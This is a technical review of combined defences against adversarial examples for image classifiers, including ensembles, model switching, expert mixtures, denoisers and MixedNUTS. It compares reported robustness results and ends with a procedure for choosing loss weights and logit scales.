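In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence whose components are all parts of one network. The network receives noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction, and a rule designed to ignore outliers combines the predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 48% on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. They also found that perturbations made to attack the network resembled the target class, and took this as a sign that it relied on features people would recognise.

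Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that the randomness and the combining rule caused severe gradient masking. Their adaptive attack brought accuracy close to zero. Fort replied in 2025 that an error in the attack code had let perturbations exceed the budget by up to 20 times. With the error corrected, the attack left about 14% accuracy on CIFAR-100, less than a third of what the defence's designers had reported.

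### Random switching

*AdvMS*, short for adversarially trained model switching, hides from the attacker which network will answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvMS*, build it in three steps:

1. Train $M$ networks of the same design adversarially, each from a different random start.
2. Keep all of them in memory.
3. For every image, choose one at random to classify it.

They argue that a combined defence should use different sources of robustness with different drawbacks. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, while switching between networks takes more memory. Both also have diminishing returns, since most of the benefit of adversarial training came with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, and the largest gain from switching came from adding the second network.

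How much switching can add depends on transfer. Let $c_m(\delta)$ be 1 if network $m$ classifies the perturbed image correctly and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\min_\delta \frac{1}{M}\sum_m c_m(\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \min_\delta c_m(\delta)$$

The left side is the chance of a correct answer when the attacker must choose one perturbation before the draw. The right side is that chance when the attacker knows the draw in advance. The two are equal if one perturbation fools every network that can be fooled, and switching between networks is then no more accurate under attack than the average network.

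An attacker can counter the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Wang and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, each with and without EOT. AdvMS outperformed both adversarial training alone and switching alone in all these tests. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, switching among five networks could reduce PGD's success rate from 100% to around 25% while lowering clean accuracy by less than 3%. Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 15% for the same effect.

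AdvMS thus partly withstood an attack designed for its randomness. But the tests did not include AutoAttack or momentum, and Awad and colleagues later found that perturbations transfer especially well between adversarially trained networks. That would reduce the benefit of switching between them. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly also has an advantage, because a picture that fools one network in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

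### A gate and its experts

Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE), described by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, gives more weight to the networks best suited to each image. One expert is trained on clean images, four against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks of two sizes, and in the full version others on simulated fog and snow. A gate, itself a ResNet-18, looks at the image and produces one weight $w_i$ per expert. The weights add up to one, and the system returns

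$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is the output of expert $i$. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train each expert separately on its own kind of image.
2. Fix all of each expert's layers except the last.
3. Attack the complete system, gate included, alternating between attack types.
4. Update the gate and the experts' last layers on the resulting images, then repeat from step 3.

The third step matters because MoRE contains a clean expert, and such a component severely reduced the ℓ∞ accuracy of Gong and colleagues' hypernetwork defence. MoRE's gate is trained on attacks designed to exploit it.

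The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 1.0 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. Worst-case training and MSD are the single-network methods from the previous section.

| System | Clean | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 expert alone | 80.73 | 47.97 | 39.29 |
| ℓ∞ expert alone | 81.28 | 35.57 | 48.01 |
| Worst-case training | 69.96 | 44.13 | 42.43 |
| MSD | 76.21 | 43.92 | 42.83 |
| MoRE | 81.75 | 48.75 | 41.95 |
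| MoRE with weather experts | 83.12 | 47.03 | 40.86 |

MoRE matches the ℓ2 expert but scores six points below the ℓ∞ expert. It scores more than five points higher than MSD on clean images and nearly five points higher under ℓ2 attack, but slightly lower under ℓ∞ attack. MoRE uses six ResNet-18 networks, while MSD uses one.

MoRE scored 65.2% in fog and 62.0% in snow, while the experts dedicated to those conditions scored 88.4% and 82.7%. These results don't support Xu and colleagues' claim that MoRE performs about as well as each expert in that expert's specialty.

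MoRE kept 46.2% accuracy against RayS, a black-box attack, in ℓ∞. PGD lowered its accuracy further, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking. The study's only other attack was DeepFool. It did not include an attack with a loss designed to mislead the gate, or a count of the images that withstood every attack.

### Competing denoisers

Akhtar and colleagues put a single cleaning network in front of the classifier. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, train several denoisers, or generators, to compete. Each takes in a perturbed picture and returns a new one. Another network, the discriminator, scores how much a picture looks like a clean one.

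1. Train every generator to return its input unchanged, so that all start level.
2. Pick an attack at random and perturb a batch of images.
3. Pass the images through all the generators and score the results.
4. Update only the generator with the highest score.
5. Update the discriminator on the generators' pictures and on clean ones.

The generators partly specialise during training, even without labels for which attack produced an image or what the image shows. At test time, the classifier receives the highest-scoring picture.

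The experiments used MNIST and nine kinds of perturbation, including FGSM, PGD and several types of random noise. The first row of the table below is the mean score of single generators, each trained and tested on one attack.

| | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generators, mean score | 96.6% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Trained separately, then joined | 94.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
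| Trained jointly | 84.4% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The jointly trained system's accuracy fell by 21 points when the number of attacks rose from three to nine, while the mean for generators trained on a single attack fell by 18. Most of the decline therefore comes from the harder attacks in the larger sets. These included noise so strong that people could no longer read the digits, and even a generator trained only on that noise reached just 11% to 19%. Joint training lowered accuracy by 12 to 17 points relative to the single-attack generators, and this gap did not clearly grow as attacks were added.

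Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk computed all the perturbations against the undefended classifier. This matters a great deal at their PGD budget of 0.5, because no defence could do much better than chance against the worst perturbations of that size. A single generator scored 93.5% against PGD, so it can undo one familiar kind of perturbation.

### Grading the perturbation

Mild cleaning leaves large perturbations in place, while strong cleaning damages images that didn't need it. In *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate the amount of noise before cleaning an image. They estimate it from patches with little texture, where noise is easiest to separate from content.

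If the estimate is below 2.13, the system compresses the picture lightly as a JPEG and flips it left to right, which disrupts the perturbation's structure. If it is higher, the system first reconstructs the picture with a deep image prior. This is an untrained network $f_\theta$ that receives fixed random noise $z$ and learns to reproduce the one picture $x'$ in front of it:

$$\min_\theta \|f_\theta(z) - x'\|_2^2$$

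Such a network reproduces broad shapes before fine detail, so stopping after 400 steps keeps the object and leaves out much of the perturbation. JPEG compression and the flip follow as before.

The team used 500 images to set the threshold at the noise level where the mild treatment's accuracy fell to 50%. They then tested a ResNet-152 on ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly without an attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ℓ∞ budgets in units of 1/255.

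| Attack | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62 | 55 | 43 | 32 |
| MI-FGSM | 81 | 75 | 60 | 44 |
| PGD | 66 | 72 | 66 | 65 |
| I-FGSM | 68 | 78 | 70 | 84 |

JPEG compression alone scored 14% under MI-FGSM at a budget of 16, so the stronger treatment helps with large perturbations of this kind. Clean accuracy was 94%.

Accuracy in the last row rises from 68% to 84% as the budget grows, which cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker allowed a perturbation of size 16 may still use one of size 2. FGSM, the simplest attack, does the most damage at every budget. Zhu and colleagues computed the attacks on the classifier without the cleaning steps, so to succeed the perturbations had to transfer to a system in which the classifier receives a different image. I-FGSM is similarly weak when it transfers between networks.

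At a budget of 16, robust accuracy is therefore at most 32%, and an attack on the full system could lower it further. The attacker could also keep the noise estimate just under 2.13, so that the image receives only the mild treatment. These experiments do not include either attack.

### MAPE and unfamiliar attacks

A learned denoiser often works well against perturbations from the network it trained with and worse against others. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, address this by drawing the training perturbations from ten different networks:

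1. Choose one of the ten networks and make perturbed images on it with PGD or DIM, a transfer attack that randomly transforms the picture at each step. The budget varies between 4/255 and 12/255.
2. Mix these images with clean ones and pass them to the denoiser, which estimates the perturbation in each.
3. Subtract the estimate and give the result to the chosen network.
4. Update the denoiser to lower that network's cross-entropy, leaving the network itself unchanged.

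The first step favours networks whose outputs differ most from those of the network just used, and disfavours networks that have already had many turns. Suppose three candidates have difference scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and have had 60, 20 and 20 turns. The factor for past turns is then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and multiplying it by the difference scores and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The paper calls this factor "negative momentum", but it is unrelated to momentum attacks.

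Training the denoiser with several networks improves accuracy against perturbations from an unfamiliar network. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, average accuracy under these perturbations was 64.4% when the denoiser had trained with one network, 67.4% when networks were chosen at random from ten, and 69.9% with the scheduling rule.

The main tests used four attacks that were not used in training: FGSM, I-FGSM, a stronger form of PGD, and VNIM, which combines look-ahead momentum with gradients from nearby points. At a budget of 8/255, MAPE's average accuracy was 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on Mini-ImageNet. Perturbations made on a vision transformer were harder to remove, and accuracy against them was 64% to 66% on Mini-ImageNet. The same denoiser also protected two classifiers that it had not been trained with.

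These attacks are similar to the training attacks, since all of them follow gradients within an ℓ∞ budget. The tests include no universal or sparse perturbations, so they don't show whether MAPE could remove a perturbation like JSMA's.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the denoiser and classifier together. The next table compares MAPE with adversarial training on Mini-ImageNet. In the middle column, the attacker trains a copy of the complete defence and transfers perturbations from it.

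| Defence and attack | Transfer from an unfamiliar network | Transfer from a copy of the defence | Attack on the defence itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, I-FGSM | 70.28 | 54.42 | 0.11 |
| MAPE, VNIM | 69.92 | 51.29 | 2.34 |
| Adversarial training, I-FGSM | 56.28 | 29.22 | 15.42 |
| Adversarial training, VNIM | 55.59 | 29.04 | 16.33 |

MAPE is better when the attacker lacks its weights, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker who has them. VNIM does slightly better than I-FGSM when the attack has to transfer between models and slightly worse when it doesn't, which is consistent with its extra steps being meant to improve transfer.

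Liu and colleagues reply that this failure is common to defences designed for black-box attacks, and their own results for two earlier denoisers support this claim. They suggest adding losses from adversarial training, such as TRADES, but leave testing this to future work.

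## Choosing logit scales and loss weights, from 2018

Many combined defences add several losses or mix the outputs of several networks. Their designers have to choose the loss weights and logit scales that set how much each part counts.

Weighting a single loss doesn't change the direction of its gradient, but when two losses are added, their relative weights affect the direction of the combined gradient. Suppose one loss has a gradient of length 3 with respect to the network's parameters, and another has a gradient of length 0.3 at right angles to it. With equal weights, the sum points within 6° of the first gradient, so the second loss has almost no effect on training. Weights of 1 and 10 make the two weighted gradients equally long, so their sum lies at 45° to each.

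The loss values don't show this imbalance. Adding 100 to a loss leaves its gradient unchanged, and a loss of 5 can have a smaller gradient than a loss of 0.5. Several of the methods below still set their weights from loss values, which takes less computation because comparing gradients requires a separate backward pass for each loss.

### A weight for every kind of mistake

For a self-driving car, reading a stop sign as a yield sign is far more dangerous than the reverse. Luo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks*, therefore give every such mistake its own weight. The better of their two versions adds this term to the cross-entropy:

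$$\lambda \sum_{i\neq t} M_{t,i}\,(p_i - p_t)$$

Here $t$ is the true class, $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and $M_{t,i}$ is the weight on mistaking $t$ for $i$. For the cat picture, with probabilities of 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", the sum is −0.98 when both weights are 1. Raising the weight on "dog" to 10 lowers the sum to −4.76, but the loss term now pushes the probability of "dog" down ten times as hard.

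CIFAR-10 has ten classes and therefore 90 such weights. Luo and colleagues set them with a greedy search that keeps clean accuracy above a floor:

1. Set every weight to 1 and rank the mistakes by how much harm they would do.
2. Train the network. If clean accuracy on held-out images is above the floor, raise the weight on the most harmful mistake by a fixed step and train again.
3. When accuracy falls below the floor, undo the last increase and move on to the next mistake.

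The average version aims for a high weighted average of the accuracies under all the targeted attacks. A worst-case version raises the weights on the mistakes that attackers can currently cause most easily, several at a time so that the search doesn't keep jumping between them. The average version needs at least one training run per mistake, or at least 90 for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for a dataset of 43 types of German road sign.

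On CIFAR-10, with at most one point of clean accuracy lost, the weighted average under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 76.4%, compared with 55.4% for ordinary PGD training. The worst-case version raised the lowest accuracy for any mistake from 39.4% to 56.3%. Both versions used only PGD perturbations in training. Adding I-FGSM and Carlini and Wagner perturbations raised the 76.4% to 84.3% and the 56.3% to 64.8%, but that network had trained on all three attacks used in the test.

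The weighted average also favours the configurable defence. Six randomly chosen mistakes made up 80% of the average, and only this defence was trained with that information. Luo and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of other defences.

### One network for every weight

Shared adversarial training used one weight to balance perturbed and clean images. Many other forms of adversarial training do the same, weighting the loss on perturbed images by λ and the loss on clean images by 1 − λ. At λ = 1, the network trains only on perturbed images. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) says this causes a significant drop in clean accuracy. Trying another value of λ normally requires training another network.

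Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, avoid this by making λ a second input to the network. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random λ for each image in the batch.
2. Convert it into a vector, from which small extra networks compute a factor and an offset for each channel of the main network's features.
3. Run PGD on the network with these settings.
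4. Update the network using the same λ in the loss.

After training, the user can change the balance between clean and robust accuracy by entering a different λ.

The first version did clearly worse than networks trained for a single λ. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained separate networks on CIFAR-10, each with λ fixed at a value from 0 to 1. They then compared the running means and variances that the last batch-normalisation layer uses to standardise the features. These largely overlapped for all the nonzero values of λ, but those for λ = 0 were far from the rest, even from those for λ = 0.1.

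They therefore gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for λ = 0 and one for every other value. They report that with this change the single network did about as well as the separately trained ones, and sometimes better. An extended version also lets the user choose how many of the network's channels to run, trading accuracy for speed.

Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network has a similar design, but its extra input is the attack's budget, which a defender can't know. Here the input is the defender's own preference. The defender still has to choose its value, but can compare many on held-out images without retraining.

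### Favouring the worst-handled attack

With several attacks in training, the weights can also change as the network learns. In 2021, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, set out to minimise the largest of $k$ losses, one per attack. Their method gives each loss a weight $w_i$, which starts at 1 and grows faster when the loss is high:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{\eta L_i}$$

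The method divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities. For each batch, it draws one attack with these probabilities and trains only on that attack. If two attacks start at 50% each and have losses of 0.5 and 1.5, an update with η = 1 changes their probabilities to 27% and 73%. A second update with the same losses changes them to 12% and 88%.

The method sets aside a tenth of the training images to compute the losses used in the update. On CIFAR-10, it updates the weights every five epochs.

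Awasthi and colleagues prove that a more demanding version of their method comes close to the best possible worst-case loss. The proof assumes bounded losses, a nearly optimal solution to the weighted training problem in every round, and a final ensemble of the networks from all rounds. In practice, they use ordinary PGD training and average the parameters of the last three networks.

They tested the method with six attacks. Each attack limits the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, either on the pixels or on the image's spatial frequencies. The comparison included a round robin, which uses the attacks in a fixed order, and a greedy rule, which always trains on the attack with the highest loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, and "all six" counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

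| Method | Clean | Mean of six | Lowest of six | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 81.8 | 52.4 | 30.0 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 78.6 | 50.4 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, last network | 79.6 | 49.7 | 35.7 | 33.2 |
| Multiplicative weights, three averaged | 80.7 | 52.3 | 39.1 | 36.2 |

The round robin is as good as multiplicative weights on mean accuracy, but its lowest accuracy is nine points worse. The better choice therefore depends on whether the goal is average or worst-case accuracy.

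Part of multiplicative weights' lead over the greedy rule comes from averaging the last three networks, which the greedy rule didn't do. Without averaging, the lead was only about one point, while results varied by around six points between runs. Multiplicative weights helped much more on MNIST, where accuracy against all six attacks was 35.3% without averaging, compared with 12.3% for the greedy rule and 3.7% for the round robin.

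Raising the lowest accuracy can reduce accuracy under other attacks. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, with two pixel attacks and rotations of up to 30°, multiplicative weights raised the lowest accuracy from the greedy rule's 24.1% to 32.9%, but reduced accuracy under rotation from 61.3% to 33.9%.

Training on all six attacks took 9.5 hours, compared with 7.7 for pixel ℓ∞ perturbations alone. The test used the same six types of attack as training and tuning, so the gains may not extend to other types.

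### Choosing attacks with a bandit

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also train on one attack at a time, but choose each attack by how much it has helped so far. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of finding the best slot machine while paying for every try. CAS fine-tunes an already robust network on 21 attacks. Three use the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and most of the others imitate effects such as fog, blur or wood grain.

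Each attack $v$ earns a reward $R_v$ with two parts. One measures how fast the attack's own loss has been falling, and the other how the losses of other attacks changed while CAS was training on $v$. The reward enters the score

$$e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ is the number of times CAS has used the attack and $N$ is the total for all attacks. The square root favours attacks that CAS has rarely tried. CAS multiplies the score by a weight for the attack's importance, then draws the next attack with probability proportional to the result.

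The rewards use the logarithms of the losses, so a drop from 4 to 2 gives the same reward as a drop from 0.4 to 0.2. This stops attacks with large losses from dominating the choice of attack. However, the network's update uses the original loss, so an attack with a large gradient moves the parameters further whenever CAS selects it.

Wang and colleagues gave each of the three norm attacks a weight of 6 and each of the other 18 attacks a weight of 1, so each group made up half of the average. On CIFAR-10, CAS reached 51.8% on this average, choosing attacks at random reached 51.4%, and PCGrad reached 52.1%. PCGrad computes the gradients of all 21 attacks at every step and removes conflicts between them. The standard deviations for CAS and random choice were about 0.4 points, as large as the gap between the two methods. On SVHN the gap was wider, with 57.8% for CAS and 55.9% for random choice.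 Averaged over three datasets, CAS took 2,408 seconds, random choice 2,387 and PCGrad 47,824.

Wang and colleagues also varied the weight on the norm attacks. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The last column is calculated from the two group averages, with both groups counted equally in every row.

| Weight on each norm attack | Clean | Norm attacks | Other attacks | Reported average | Equal halves |
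|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.10 | 50.37 | 52.96 | 52.59 | 51.67 |
| 3 | 84.80 | 52.57 | 52.52 | 52.54 | 52.55 |
| 6 | 85.26 | 52.91 | 50.67 | 51.79 | 51.79 |
| 12 | 84.50 | 53.18 | 49.19 | 51.95 | 51.19 |

A higher weight helps against the norm attacks and hurts against the others. The reported averages change little, and Wang and colleagues conclude that overall robustness is stable. But those averages appear to use the same weights as training, so each row is averaged differently. When the two groups of attacks count equally, a weight of 3 does best, beating the 6 they used in the main experiments by 0.76 points, twice the lead of CAS over random choice.

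On MultiRobustBench, an outside benchmark, CAS had a better robustness score than the comparison method on one network and a worse score on three. It needed far less computation on two of those three.

### Two teachers of different strength

Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, adjust both logit scales and loss weights. One teacher is accurate on clean images and the other is robust. The student learns to match the first teacher's probabilities on clean images and the second's on perturbed ones:

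$$w_{\text{nat}}\, L_{\text{nat}} + w_{\text{adv}}\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

Each loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Unlike defensive distillation, this method trains on perturbed images and leaves the student's temperature at 1.

The clean teacher is far more confident than the robust one. On CIFAR-10, its probabilities had an entropy of about 0.05, compared with 0.96 for the robust teacher and a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. After each training step, the method therefore raises the temperature of the teacher with the lower entropy by 0.001 and lowers the other's by the same amount, keeping both between 1 and 10. By the end of training, the entropies were 1.05 and 0.98.

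For the loss weights, the method compares each loss with its own starting value:

$$\tilde L(t) = \frac{L(t)}{L(0)}, \qquad r_{\text{nat}} = \frac{\tilde L_{\text{nat}}}{\tilde L_{\text{nat}} + \tilde L_{\text{adv}}}$$

If the clean loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the adversarial loss to 60%, the target weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The actual weights move 2.5% of the way towards these targets at each step, so training gradually gives more weight to the teacher from which the student has learned less.

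This rule balances relative progress but not gradient lengths. In the example with gradients of length 3 and 0.3, both weights would be 0.5 if both losses had fallen by half, so the student would still move almost entirely along the longer gradient.

Zhao and colleagues tested the two adjustments separately. Their measure was the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Adjustment | Mean of clean and PGD accuracy |
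|---|---|
| None | 68.18% |
| Loss weights only | 69.05% |
| Temperatures only | 69.61% |
| Both | 69.94% |

Adjusting the temperatures helped more than adjusting the loss weights, which added only 0.33 points once the temperatures were balanced. Starting both teachers at a temperature of 8 instead of 1 lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 42.5% under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

The full method was more accurate than RSLAD, an earlier method with one robust teacher, on clean images (88.2% against 84.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (47.4% against 51.0%). Averaged over clean and attacked images, the two methods are nearly equal, at 67.8% for the full method and 67.5% for RSLAD. RSLAD is the better choice for a defender who cares mainly about attacks.

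### MixedNUTS

Logit scales also matter after training, when a defender mixes the outputs of several networks. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines an accurate classifier that has no robustness with a robust one that makes more mistakes on clean images. The method relies on the fact that robust networks are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even when right answers on attacked images are compared with wrong answers on clean ones. Ordinary networks under attack are often confidently wrong.

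The mixture averages probabilities, with a mixing weight α between 0.5 and 1 on the robust network:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a_i + \alpha\, q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the robust network's probability for class $i$. MixedNUTS sets the accurate network's temperature to zero, so $a_i$ is 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the others. The accurate network can't contribute more than 1 − α, however confident it is. The clean component that made Gong and colleagues' hypernetwork defence fail had no such limit.

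The margin is the difference between the two largest probabilities. If the robust network's margin is above (1 − α)/α, that network determines the label, whatever the accurate network predicts.

#### A two-class example

Suppose an attacked picture and a clean picture both show a cat, and the only other class is "dog". On the attacked picture, the accurate network wrongly gives "dog" a probability of 1, a margin of 1. The robust network correctly gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, a margin of 0.6. On the clean picture, the accurate network is right, but the robust network gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, so it is wrong with a margin of 0.2.

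| Mixing weight α | Attacked picture: cat, dog | Clean picture: cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48, 0.52 (wrong) | 0.64, 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.46, 0.54 (wrong) |

The attacked picture is classified correctly when $0.6\alpha > 1-\alpha$, which means α must be above 0.625. The clean picture is classified correctly when $0.2\alpha < 1-\alpha$, which means α must be below 0.833. Both are therefore classified correctly at any mixing weight between these limits. If the robust network's margins were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the range would widen to 0.526–0.909.

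Changing the logit scale alone can't produce this improvement, because it moves both margins in the same direction. Doubling the robust network's logits raises the margins from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.88 and 0.38, and slightly narrows the range, to 0.531–0.722. Widening the range requires a transformation that increases large margins and decreases small ones.

#### Three parameters

MixedNUTS first standardises the robust network's logits for each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which removes any effect of their original scale. With $\hat z$ for a standardised logit, the transformation is

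$$u = \mathrm{GELU}(\hat z + c), \qquad z' = s\cdot \mathrm{sgn}(u)\,|u|^p$$

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. The offset $c$ determines which logits it suppresses. An exponent $p$ above 1 stretches large values and shrinks small ones. The factor $s$ is an ordinary logit scale.

Bai and colleagues choose the three parameters and α together:

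1. Attack the robust network on 1,000 images and save the logits wherever it is still right.
2. Save its logits for the clean images that it gets wrong.
3. Try eight values of each parameter, 512 combinations in all.
4. For each combination, set α so that a chosen share of the correct attacked predictions, such as 98.5%, have margins of at least (1 − α)/α.
5. Keep the combination for which the fewest clean mistakes reach this threshold, since the accurate network can correct the rest.

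The attack took about an hour for CIFAR-100, and the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop because it only reuses saved logits. Adjusting the required share in step 4 changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining.

#### Results and checks

The base networks were among the best available at the time. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that Bai and colleagues adapted to MixedNUTS.

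| Data | Accurate network | Robust network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50%, 0.00% | 93.27%, 71.07% | 95.19%, 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38%, 0.00% | 75.22%, 42.67% | 83.08%, 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18%, 0.00% | 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained almost eight points of clean accuracy and lost less than one point of robust accuracy. The transformation accounts for much of this result. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a mixture without it scored 77.6% on clean images and 39.9% under attack, compared with 82.8% and 41.6% for MixedNUTS. The accurate network's temperature mattered far less, since raising it from 0 to 1 at the same clean accuracy lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.3 points.

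The adaptive attack was necessary because a temperature of zero removes the accurate network's gradient, and the transformation flattens parts of the robust network's gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore computed gradients on a smoother copy of the system and tested the resulting perturbations on the real one. When their attack followed the gradient only through the transformed logits, CIFAR-100 accuracy appeared to be 42.97% instead of 41.80%. The gradient-free Square Attack also found 12 images that the other attacks had missed when this weaker version was used, but none when the stronger version was used.

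The search may not have found the best parameters, for two reasons. First, it uses perturbations made before the transformation. When Bai and colleagues recomputed them for the transformed CIFAR-100 network, 66.7% of its clean mistakes were above the threshold, compared with 50.0% in the original search. The AutoAttack results don't have this problem. Second, all three values chosen for CIFAR-10 were at the edge of the search range, so a wider search might have found a better combination, though Bai and colleagues warn that very large exponents can cause numerical problems.

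Tuning on 300 images instead of 1,000 gave almost the same results on CIFAR-100. With 100 images, clean accuracy rose to 85.1% and robust accuracy fell to 39.5%.

### A procedure for choosing the values

These results support the following procedure for a new defence:

1. **Fix the goal before the search.** Decide between average and worst-case accuracy, and set a minimum for clean accuracy. If some attacks matter more, write down their importance separately from the training weights. Otherwise the measure changes with the weights, as it did in the CAS sensitivity test.

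2. **Keep the test attacks out of tuning.** Use separate images as well. Awasthi and colleagues held out images but used the same six attack types throughout, while Zhao and colleagues chose the starting temperature from results under three of their main test attacks. A defender could tune with PGD and keep AutoAttack and a newly computed universal perturbation for the final test.

3. **Search over a wide enough range.** Measuring the length of each loss's gradient gives a sensible starting point for the weights. The lengths change during training, so the defender should measure them more than once. If the best value is at the edge of the range, extend the range and search again.

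4. **Repeat the attacks with rescaled logits.** Divide the final logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 in the attacker's copy of the system, as Croce and Hein did, and also multiply them by the same factors. A large drop in accuracy under attack means that the original test suffered from gradient masking. Keep the lowest result. In a mixture, rescaling one component can change the labels, so any perturbation found that way has to be tested on the unchanged system.

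5. **Report the neighbouring settings.** Give clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack and accuracy against all attacks together for several values on either side of the chosen one, with the spread over repeated runs. If moving to a neighbouring value changes the result by more than the defence's lead over its rivals, that lead may come from tuning.
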